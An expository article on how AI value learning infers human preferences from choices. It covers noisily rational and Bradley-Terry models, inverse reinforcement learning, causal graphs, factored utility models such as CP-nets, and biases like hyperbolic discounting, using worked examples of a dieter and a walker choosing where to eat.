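# Models of human preferences and decision-making for AI value learning

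## Why does learning human values require a model of how people choose?

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on how a machine can use people's choices, judgements or corrections to infer what they want, so that it can act on it. Engineers turned to it because goals are hard to write down and records of what people do are plentiful.

A person's choices depend on what she values, but also on what she believes, how tired she is, which options are within reach and how carefully she is thinking. To infer her values from her choices, an AI must make assumptions about these other factors. Those assumptions make up the behavioural model, which describes how a person's values and beliefs lead to her choices. Every method of value learning contains such a model, whether or not its designers wrote it down.

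### One slice of cake

Suppose a woman on a diet eats cake that a host offers her. An AI that orders her groceries observes this and has to decide what to buy.

Suppose an AI sees a woman on a diet choose to eat cake. If she chooses well, she weighed the pleasure against the diet and preferred the cake, so the AI should buy cake. If she gave in to temptation, she would have preferred to refuse and will be sorry tomorrow, so the AI should keep cake out of the house. If she believed the cake contained no sugar, her choice reflects that mistake, and the AI should tell her what is in it. The AI sees the same choice in all three cases, and its response differs only because it assumes something different about how she decides.

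Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. She has a weakness for crisps and manages it by keeping only a few small bags at home, but over time the pantry replaces them with large ones. Although the pantry predicts her eating very well, its makers had promised that it would learn her preferences, and ten more years of eating records would only improve the prediction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit, where a model can predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

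There is some evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022), who studied the algorithm that ranks posts by a user's existing friends. In the United States, it placed posts by Black friends systematically lower for White users and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it placed posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued the posts of both groups about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern, and people choose new friends more deliberately. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the ranking algorithm had learned from quick, half-automatic clicks, and add that time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory simulation of a recommender. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because people's survey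 answers about race and religion may be more even-handed than their actual preferences.

A designer could try to avoid modelling how people choose, either by taking every choice at face value or by deciding in advance what is good for everybody and treating departures from it as errors. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that respecting all choices does little about people's mistakes, while steering everyone towards the same behaviour ignores the fact that people want different things. For example, a dieter who eats cake may need help refusing it, but her neighbour may eat it simply because she likes cake.

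A designer might also have an AI copy people without learning what they value, but the AI would then copy their mistakes too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". An AI that copied the dieter would choose cake for her as often as she does. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can tell which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore considers the model of human mistakes to be the main part of the problem.

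### From values to choices and back

A reward function assigns each outcome or step a number for how good it is. Decision theorists use "utility" in much the same sense. The dieter's reward function might give 2 to an evening with cake and 1 to an evening without. A policy specifies which action a person takes in each situation, or with what probability, for instance "when there is cake after dinner, eat it 73% of the time". The behavioural model maps a reward function to a policy. In value learning, the AI sees some of the actions the policy produced and tries to work back to the reward function.

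Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a pulse of sound takes to come back. The crew uses physics to work out the speed of sound in the water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity, and then uses that speed to convert the time into a distance. If they have the wrong speed, the distances will be wrong even if the clock is precise.

The most common behavioural model in AI is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational after a distribution in statistical mechanics. People choose better options more often, and the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. In the form that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give, with b for what they call the rationality parameter and u for the expected utility of an option c:

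P(c) is proportional to exp(b × u(c))

With only two options, A and B, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so

P(A over B) = exp(b × u(A)) / (exp(b × u(A)) + exp(b × u(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(b × u(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(u(A) - u(B))))

This two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 she is equally likely to pick either option, and as b grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better one approaches 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probabilities.

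To run the formula backwards, solve it for the difference:

u(A) - u(B) = (1/b) × ln(P / (1 - P))

Suppose the dieter eats the cake on 73 evenings out of 100. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so if b = 1, the cake is worth about 1 unit more to her than going without. If b = 2, it is worth only about 0.5 more, because a more reliable chooser needs a smaller gap in value to eat the cake equally often. We can calculate the product of b and the gap from her choices, but we can't determine either one separately.

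No positive value of b, however, makes the gap negative. If she eats the cake more often than not, the noisily rational model implies that she wants it, and the choice of b only affects how much. To represent temptation, the behavioural model needs another part. Let the cake have a pull t that affects her choice but does not count towards what she values:

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b(u(cake) - u(no cake) + t)))

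With b = 1 and t = 3, a rate of 73% over the same hundred evenings now implies that u(cake) - u(no cake) = -2, meaning the woman would much rather not eat the cake. Watching her for longer won't distinguish t = 0 from t = 3, since both fit a rate of 73%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the problem has no natural limit, since even the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences can fit the behaviour.

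Someone who always chose the better option would reveal only the order of their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any numbers in the right order represent such preferences equally well, so 2 and 1 would do, and so would 200 and 1. The noise in her choices, such as an occasional evening without cake, lets the formula measure the size of the gap between the two options, but the measurement is good only if her lapses follow the exponential rule.

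People do not always choose as the formula predicts. Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available. If the dieter is equally inclined to cake and to fruit, each has a probability of one half. If a second, practically identical cake is added, the formula gives each of the three items one third, so the predicted chance that she takes fruit falls from a half to a third even though the second cake offers her nothing new. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. A more general problem is that human errors tend to be systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities, none of which average out over repeated choices as random slips do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*,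 therefore ask how accurate the behavioural model must be for the values inferred with it to be trustworthy.

### From revealed preference to language models

The idea that choices reveal preferences predates computing. Paul Samuelson gave an early statement of it in economics in 1938, and it later became known as "revealed preference". Psychologists had already begun to treat choice as probabilistic. Louis Thurstone did so in 1927, and Duncan Luce later did so in a 1959 book that contains the constant-ratio rule, from which the exponential formula follows.

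Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in a different way in the 1970s. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains his derivation. An option's utility is the sum of v, which is the same for everyone with the same observed traits, and e, which varies between individuals. Each person chooses the option with the highest total, without error, but the analyst can't see e and treats it as random. A person then picks A over B whenever e(B) - e(A) is smaller than v(A) - v(B). If the e terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is given by the two-option formula above with v in place of u. Here b is inversely proportional to the spread of e.

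Thurstone and Luce attributed the randomness to the person, while McFadden attributed it to the analyst's ignorance. The formula and the data are the same under both interpretations, so an economist who wants to know how many commuters will take the train can ignore the difference. But it matters for an AI that acts on someone's behalf. If the dieter's 27 evenings without cake were slips, the AI would serve her best by giving her cake every night. If she had a reason on each of those evenings that the AI could not see, such as a large lunch, then cake every night would be wrong 27 times in 100.

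People also act in sequences, where one step matters mainly for what it leads to. John Rust extended McFadden's approach to such cases in 1987. In computer science, the corresponding work began with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour and found that, even then, a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

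*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists and computer scientists have since converged on nearly the same mathematics. The probability of an action again follows the exponential formula, but with u replaced by the action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that come after. Economists mostly want to forecast the effects of policies, while computer scientists want to train machines for tasks that have no ready-made reward function, such as scrambling an egg. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

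Developers of language models rely on the two-option formula. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings or choices. In the usual version, the network gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the Bradley-Terry formula, with b fixed at 1, predicts the recorded choices as closely as possible from the differences between scores. An answer that scores one point above its rival should win 73% of comparisons. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that this procedure shares its central assumption with inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward function describes human preferences well and that people approximately maximise it. An annotator who tends to favour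 confident answers, or who misses an error in a long one, has a lapse like the dieter's, and training will fit the reward model to that lapse as if it were a preference.

### What a causal graph adds

The three explanations of why the dieter eats the cake involve different causes. A causal graph makes such causes explicit by drawing arrows between variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can directly change the second. In the dieter's case, her liking for sweet things, her concern for her health, her belief about the sugar and whether cake is within reach might each have an arrow to "eats cake".

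An intervention sets one variable from outside and lets the others respond. This deletes the arrows pointing into that variable in the graph, because its usual causes no longer control it. The result can differ greatly from what observation suggests. Suppose the dieter has guests on half of all evenings. With guests, she puts the cake on the table nine times in ten and eats some eight times in ten. Alone, she puts it out one time in ten and eats some two times in ten, fetching it from the fridge if she has to. Whether she eats is affected only by the presence of guests, not by where the cake is.

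Over 100 evenings, the cake is on the table 50 times, and she eats it on 37 of those evenings (74%). On the other 50 evenings she eats it 13 times (26%). The cake's position predicts well whether she eats it, but has no effect on how often she does. If someone else put the cake on the table every evening, she would eat it on 40 of the 50 evenings with guests and 10 of the 50 alone, or 50% overall. The rate would also be 50% if someone hid it in the fridge every evening. A helper who read the 74% as an effect of the cake's position would move the cake without changing how often she eats it. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives a shorter example, in which margarine consumption correlates well with the divorce rate, though no one thinks margarine causes divorce. The essay proposes that a model used to make causal claims should also predict well after the relevant intervention.

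Interventions can also help explain why the dieter eats cake. If she was misinformed about its sugar content, she should eat less once she is told how much it contains. If she was tempted, she should eat less once the cake is moved to the cellar. But eating less after the move would fit equally well with a mild liking for cake that doesn't justify a walk downstairs. Calling the mild liking a value and the temptation a weakness requires a normative assumption about what counts as a person's value and what counts as an error, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

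### Opaque and inspectable models

All the behavioural models so far have few parts, each with a name. Large neural networks are an alternative and often predict better. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that machine-learning algorithms can now outperform classic economic models at predicting the outcomes of bargaining, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages, though she adds that this accuracy comes with a drawback.

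For value learning, one drawback of such a network is that a person cannot see what it has taken to be a value. A network trained on the dieter's evenings might predict 73%, and adjust the figure correctly for weekdays and weather, without containing any number that stands for temptation. The formula with u, b and t is inspectable, meaning that it has parts a person can read, test and change separately. An inspectable model does not strictly have to be small, but small size helps. The reward function behind the Google Maps result has 360 million parameters, more than anyone can read. Using a familiar formula is not enough either. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that analysts can use, or misuse, the exponential model without any theory of choice, in which case its coefficients only summarise the data.

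A model with inspectable parts helps an overseer find and correct a wrong assumption. If the grocery AI begins to order more cake, the overseer can look up t, find that the designers set it to zero, and see that the AI treats every slice as something the dieter wants on reflection. The dieter can object to that one assumption, and the overseer can change t without changing the model's estimate of her taste in bread. With an opaque network, the overseer would usually have to collect more examples, retrain it, and check whether anything else changed.

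A model with separate parts also helps when conditions change. Rawat and Rust distinguish structural models, which try to recover preferences and beliefs, from reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that it is hard to tell from past data what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. These results come from a simulation and depend on the estimated preferences being right, but a summary of behaviour under the old tax could not have produced them.

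A model's components can be wrong even when each has a clear label and the overall prediction is accurate. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team forecast how many people would use BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. He recalled in Access Magazine that the team predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15% and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. By his own account, the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of reaching it by car or bus. They had also expected too many people to keep using buses. The team could not have found these errors from the total alone. They found them because the model treated these quantities separately and because they interviewed the same people again once the trains were running.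 A planner who trusted the 6.3% forecast and used the same model to decide how much parking to build at the stations would have built too little.

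## How can a person's values be divided into parts that can be inspected?

Suppose the grocery AI plans ten evenings at a time, each with or without cake, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible plans. An AI with a separate utility for every plan could represent anything the dieter might feel about them, but she would be unlikely to read the whole table, and the AI would see only 36 of her plans in a year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an unrestricted utility function can also fit behaviour in useless ways. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence explains the purchases but doesn't help predict the next ones.

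A factored model splits a person's values into named parts and combines them by a stated rule, so it needs fewer numbers than an unfactored one. Every split assumes the person doesn't care about certain combinations of things. Decision theorists have worked out what each rule assumes, so an analyst can check the assumption with the person before relying on it.

### Adding up separate attributes

The simplest rule gives each attribute of an outcome its own utility and adds them up:

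u(x1, x2, ..., xn) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Ten yes-or-no attributes then need ten weights and a constant. If cake is worth 1 to the dieter on any evening, a plan with four cake evenings is worth 4, whichever evenings they are. She can read the weight for Saturday and change it without changing the other nine.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when addition is justified in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove 2013, first published in 1995) summarises the conditions in terms of lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person ranks lotteries over it the same way whatever levels the others take. Additive independence is stricter because it requires her preferences to depend only on how probable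 each level of each attribute is, and not on which levels occur together. Her utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, exactly when additive independence holds.

Bacchus and Grove give a small example where an additive model fails. A person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy but not wealthy, 1 to being wealthy but not healthy, and 0 to being neither. She prefers a higher chance of health whether she is rich or poor, and a higher chance of wealth whether she is well or ill, so each attribute is utility independent of the other. She can choose between two lotteries. In the first, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 1/4, so the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. In the second, she has a 1/2 chance of being both healthy and wealthy and a 1/2 chance of being neither, so the expected utility is 2.5. Both lotteries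 give her an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, so any additive model gives them the same expected utility. She prefers the second because health adds 4 to her utility when she is wealthy and only 2 when she isn't.

Her values fit a product, though not a sum. Let h be 1 if she is healthy and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 if she is wealthy and 0 otherwise. Then u = (2h + 1)(w + 1) - 1 gives all four numbers. This follows a general result in Keeney and Raiffa's book. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a product plus a constant. So even when a sum fails, an analyst may still need only one function per attribute.

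An AI could easily miss the failure, because the additive function u = 2h + w predicts every choice the person makes between two certain outcomes, provided she always takes the better one. The function goes wrong only when she faces a risk. It gives both lotteries an expected utility of 1.5, so an AI that used it would have no reason to choose the one she prefers.

### Letting some attributes interact

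The dieter may enjoy cake on Monday and Thursday but regret eating it two evenings in a row. Suppose each cake is worth 1 and each pair of consecutive cake evenings subtracts 3. Cake on Monday and Thursday is then worth 2, and cake on Monday and Tuesday is worth -1. No set of ten weights can give 0 for no cake, 1 for cake on Monday alone, 1 for cake on Tuesday alone, and -1 for cake on both.

Bacchus and Grove handle such cases with generalised additive independence, which allows the attributes to form overlapping groups. The person has to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within each group. Her utility is then the sum of one entry from each group's table. The ten evenings form nine pairs of consecutive evenings, and each pair's table has four entries, so she needs 36 entries instead of 1,024.

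To find the groups, an analyst can draw a graph and link two attributes if the person still cares how they are combined when everything else stays fixed. For the cake evenings, the graph is a chain. Bacchus and Grove proved that it is always enough to have one table for each set of mutually linked attributes that can't be enlarged. But these tables can be bigger than necessary. If three attributes interact only in pairs, they are all linked to each other, so this method uses a single table for all three. With ten levels per attribute, that table has 1,000 entries, while three pairwise tables would have 300 in total.

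Overlapping tables also make inspection harder. Tuesday appears in both the Monday-Tuesday table and the Tuesday-Wednesday table, so the 1 unit that Tuesday's cake is worth can be recorded in either without changing the value of any plan. A dieter who looked only at the first table might conclude that the AI assigns no value to her having cake on Tuesday. Because value can be moved between tables in this way, the 36 entries contain only 20 independent numbers. Designers can avoid the confusion by storing only those 20: a constant, ten weights for single evenings and nine penalties for pairs of consecutive evenings.

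### Rankings without numbers

Adding up values requires numbers, and many people have neither the patience nor the ability to supply them. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) starts from this problem. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, needs only rankings. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect her preference (its parents), then ranks the attribute's levels for each combination of the parents' levels, assuming everything else stays equal.

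In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is therefore the parent of wine, and these few statements rank all four dinners:

fish and white > fish and red > vegetable and red > vegetable and white

The diner never said whether the soup or the wine matters more, but his preferences imply that the soup does. He prefers fish soup to vegetable soup when the wine is the same, so fish soup with red wine ranks above vegetable soup with red wine, even though red wine goes better with the vegetable soup. In general, a parent attribute takes priority over the attributes that depend on it. Someone who only meant to describe which wine goes with which soup would therefore also have told the AI, without intending to, that the soup matters more.

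A CP-net can also leave outcomes unranked. Suppose the diner prefers a meat main course to a fish one, and wants fish soup if the main course is meat but vegetable soup if it is fish. The net then doesn't rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine, where the soup and the wine are both wrong, against fish with vegetable soup and red wine, where only the main course is wrong. An AI that had to choose between these two dinners would need to ask him.

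The AI can find the best dinner quickly by picking the best main course, then the best soup given that course, then the best wine given that soup. The work grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can take much longer. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this comparison is NP-hard even in nets without cycles, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the number of attributes grows.

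### Using causes to decide what values may depend on

The graphs so far record whatever dependences a person's values happen to have. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) argues that beliefs about causes should restrict those dependences. For example, someone with a headache values a pill because she thinks it will help. If she learns that the pill does nothing, its value to her should no longer depend on whether her head hurts.

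To make this precise, Vassend defines the conditional value of x given y as what x adds once y is already there:

u(x given y) = u(x, y) - u(y)

If u(x given y) is the same for every y, x is value independent of y. Vassend shows that, under mild conditions, subtraction is the only way to define u(x given y) that still works when the zero point or unit of the utility scale changes.

The causal Markov condition is a standard rule about probabilities in causal graphs. Once we know a variable's direct causes, learning about anything else except its effects doesn't change its probability. For example, once we know whether the dieter has guests, learning where the cake is doesn't change the probability that she will eat it. Vassend's condition for value reverses the arrows. Once we know a variable's direct effects, they "screen off" everything except its causes, meaning that nothing else changes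 what the variable adds to the total value.

His main example is a doctor deciding whether to give an antibiotic. The drug may relieve the patient's symptoms, and it may cause an adverse reaction. Both affect how long the patient stays in hospital and how well the patient is afterwards. Some patients have a risk factor that makes the reaction more likely. If the doctor already knew whether the symptoms would ease and whether the reaction would occur, the risk factor should make no difference to the value of giving the drug. It still matters to the actual decision because the doctor doesn't know in advance whether the reaction will occur.

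The condition assumes that the graph is "value sufficient", meaning that it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. If the adverse reaction were missing from the graph, the risk factor would still affect the value of the drug, but nothing in the graph would explain why. Vassend compares this to a person who sees no connection between her orange juice and her medication until she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. Nobody can be certain that a graph includes every shared effect, so the assumption is always provisional.

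When the condition holds, the total utility is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct effects. In Vassend's illustration, high welfare adds 100 and symptom relief adds 10, while a long hospital stay subtracts 10 and an adverse reaction subtracts 30. Giving the drug adds another 5 if it brings relief without a reaction. A patient who gets the drug, feels relief, has no reaction, leaves hospital early and ends up with high welfare has a total of 100 + 10 + 5 = 115. With eight yes-or-no variables in the full graph and at most two direct effects each, the doctor needs at most 64 numbers, while a full table would need 256.

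The structure also shows which numbers to revise when causal beliefs change. Suppose the hospital starts giving a second drug that prevents the adverse reaction. The antibiotic no longer affects whether a reaction occurs, so the doctor has to reconsider the antibiotic's own term, which Vassend now sets at 2 when there is relief. The terms for welfare, length of stay and relief carry over, and the new total is 100 + 10 + 2 = 112. In general, if someone fixes a variable by intervention, only the terms of its direct causes need revising. If researchers discover a shared effect that the graph left out, the doctor has to add a term for that effect and revise the terms of its direct causes. This gives an overseer an advantage over a table of unexplained preferences, because a change in medical knowledge leaves only a few numbers to check.

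Vassend's main argument for the condition draws on causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, so one might ask whether the condition suits people who value some acts for their own sake. For example, a woman might visit a friend in hospital every week because she promised to, and think that keeping the promise is good even if the friend sleeps through the visit. The simplest version of her view fits the condition, which doesn't require an act to get all its value from its consequences. The term for the visit can be 5 whatever its effects are.

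Vassend argues that motives fit too, provided the motive is a variable in the graph. A motive is a cause of the act, and an act's effects do not screen off its causes. Suppose the woman values a visit out of loyalty more than a visit out of guilt. Each term in the sum depends on the effects of its variable, and the visit is an effect of the motive, so the difference appears in the term for the motive. An overseer who looked up only the term for the visit would miss the difference.

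The promise itself is harder to accommodate. Suppose it leads to the visit only through her memory of it, so the graph runs from promise to memory to visit. The memory then screens off the promise from the visit, so if she remembers promising, the visit must be worth the same whether or not she really promised. Many people would reject that, because they think only a real promise binds them. A modeller could add a variable called "promise kept" as a shared effect of the promise and the visit, and the condition would then allow the visit's value to depend on the promise. But "promise kept" describes the promise and the visit together, and is not a further event that they cause. If modellers can add such variables whenever they find an awkward dependence, the condition rules out very little.

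Vassend also suggests, as future work, using the condition in inverse reinforcement learning to narrow down the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. How useful this is would depend on whether the AI has the right causal graph and whether the person's values conform to it.

### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) has a computer learn the parts, whereas in the approaches described so far the analyst asks people for them. It separates what a value means in a given setting from how much weight a particular person gives it. Reward models that give a language model's answer one score per attribute make the same split between scores and weights.

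In their running example, a driver chooses between two routes. The route through the city scores -1.8 for efficiency, a measure of travel time, and -2.0 for sustainability, a measure of fuel use. The motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. A driver who weights efficiency at 2 and sustainability at 1 gives the city route a total of 2 × (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6 and the motorway 2 × (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, although it is slower and she gives efficiency twice the weight. The weights also depend on the units, so the same driver would need a different weight for efficiency if the analyst measured time in minutes instead of hours.

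The learning has two stages. First, a network learns a score for each value from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. Then inverse reinforcement learning uses these scores to search for the weights that best reproduce a particular agent's behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters in a burning building, who balanced "professionalism" (good firefighting practice) against "proximity" (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The method recovered six firefighters' weights for these values to within 0.002, and the result correctly ranked over 99% of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences.

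The other test used drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who chose routes by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned model chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but often had the wrong weights. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still ranked 95% of random pairs correctly, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. An overseer who read these weights would wrongly believe the driver cared about the environment. If the city opened a fast road that used more fuel, this mistake might lead the AI to keep her on the slower one.

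These tests were also easier than learning from people. The simulated agents followed the assumed rule, a weighted sum with no negative weights, and all shared the same definition of each value. When inferring the weights, the method had access to the agents' full policies, whereas an AI watching a person would have only a sample of actions. Naming a part also does not always make it readable. The firefighters' score for professionalism came from a neural network with three hidden layers, so an overseer could test it on examples or replace it but could not directly read its criteria for professionalism.

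### Values that do not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when a choice comes up. They object to the assumption behind most of these models, that a person already has a set of preferences to be measured. A preference only ranks one option above another. To predict what someone would endorse in a new situation, an AI needs to know her reasons for that ranking.

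They also argue that preferences can be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom might find that neither is better and that they are not equally good. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because either one total is higher or the two are equal.

A factored model can deal with incompleteness if it keeps the scores separate and doesn't require exact weights. For example, the free country might score 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and the secure country 2 and 8. With a weight of w on freedom and 1 - w on security, the totals are 2 + 6w and 8 - 6w, so the free country is better if w is above 0.5. If the woman can say only that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the model can't rank the two countries. This differs from a tie, which would be broken by raising the free country's security score from 2 to 2.5. Here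 that change only moves the break-even weight to about 0.48, which is still within her range. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend CP-nets, rewards with several separate components, and utilities expressed as ranges as ways to show an AI where a person has no settled preference.

Their own proposal also has separate parts, dividing a decision into three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then brings those evaluations onto a common scale as far as she can, and finally decides. The second step need not be a weighted sum. She might refuse to trade freedom for any amount of security, or require a minimum of security and then choose the freest country that offers it. A model can include rules like these and still be inspected.

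Building in what the values mean is harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model can't simply read concepts such as helpfulness off an outcome. To judge whether an act was helpful, the model has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. A factored model can have a part called "helpfulness", but that part would have to do this reasoning, and splitting the total into a sum doesn't explain how. If the weights also change with the situation, the model needs extra attributes to describe it, and the tables grow again.

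The weights also don't show the reasons behind them. Two people might both give security a weight of 0.6, one because she grew up poor and the other because a newspaper misled her about crime in the free country. An overseer couldn't tell them apart by their weights, but only the second person would want hers changed once she learned the truth.

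## How can a model represent false beliefs, impatience and limited attention?

To tell those two people apart, an overseer needs a model that represents a person's beliefs separately from her values. The model also has to describe how she plans, because her beliefs and values affect her choices through her plans. Inverse planning uses such a model to infer, from a person's actions, the values, beliefs and biases that probably led to them.

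In Bayesian inverse planning, a modeller writes a program that takes values, beliefs and biases as inputs and returns the probability of each action. She runs the program with many settings of the inputs and records how probable each setting makes the actions the person actually took. She then multiplies each of these probabilities by the setting's prior, which is how plausible she thought the setting was beforehand, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This last step is Bayes' rule, which is why researchers call the method Bayesian.

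Suppose Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but turns aside just before she reaches it and eats at a doughnut shop, although an identical shop was closer to where she started. The modeller tries three settings and gives each a prior of 1/3. If Alice prefers doughnuts, knows about both shops and only makes random slips, the probability that she takes this route is, say, 0.05. If she prefers the café but gives in to temptation at close range, it is 0.40. If she prefers doughnuts and doesn't know that the nearer shop is open, it is 0.35. After rescaling, the three settings have probabilities of about 6%, 50% and 44%. The modeller can nearly rule out random slips but can't tell whether Alice prefers the café. With only the first setting, the modeller would have been certain that Alice preferred doughnuts.

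Evans and colleagues wrote a program of this kind that models a person walking around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. She chooses each step by the noisily rational rule. A step's expected utility includes the later rewards she expects, which depend on what she thinks she will do after that step. The program has five inputs: the utility of each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, how strongly she discounts delayed rewards, whether she foresees her own impatience, and how noisy her choices are. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule from what she sees as she walks. Because the program is short and the programming language inverts it automatically, a modeller can add a different bias by changing a few lines.

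### Impatience that reverses a preference

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides the value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. The value then falls steeply over the first few steps and more slowly after that.

Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, and a meal at the café is worth 10. She starts five steps from the doughnut shop and seven from the café, and her route to the café passes the shop.

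| Steps walked | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| 4 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| 5 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

At the start she prefers the café. After three steps she values the two meals equally, and at the door of the shop she much prefers the doughnut, although neither meal has changed.

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. Alice prefers the café at the start only if 10 × g^7 exceeds 6 × g^5, which requires g² to be above 0.6. She prefers the doughnut at the door only if 6 exceeds 10 × g², which requires g² to be below 0.6. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that every non-exponential form of discounting allows such reversals. It also cites decades of experiments in which hyperbolic discounting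 describes people and other animals better than exponential discounting does.

Alice's choice depends on both her discount rate and whether she foresees the reversal. A naive planner assumes she will still want the café when she reaches the shop, so she takes the direct route and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated planner knows she would stop at the shop. If there is an eight-step route that keeps well away from it, she values the café by that route at 10/9 = 1.11, compared with 1.00 for the doughnut, so she takes the detour.

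An AI that leaves out this bias and sees the naive planner eat a doughnut will infer that she values doughnuts more, and may start ordering them for her. An AI that includes the bias can infer from the same walk that she values the café more. If the doughnut is worth 6 and k = 1, the café must be worth more than 8, or she would not have headed for it, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the shop. With k = 0.5, the range is about 7.7 to 12. Because the range depends on k, the AI has to infer her impatience and her values together, and a single walk gives it only a range for each.

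### Comparing the program with human judges

Each restaurant in Evans and colleagues' walks had one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the program could represent a doughnut that is delightful at first but disappointing afterwards. They also showed people the same walks and asked them for explanations.

In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go straight to the café twice, and knew she was well informed. They then rated four explanations for a new walk. They rated "she gave in to temptation" highest when she took the direct route and ended up with a doughnut, and "she avoided temptation" highest when she took the detour.

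The second experiment gave people no history and did not tell them what the walker knew. Thirty-one people wrote explanations for the direct route and 40 for the detour. People and the program had the same three most likely explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above impatience. For example, some people suggested that the walker who took the detour had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Impatience scored lower in the program because it explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as the 8 to 18 above.

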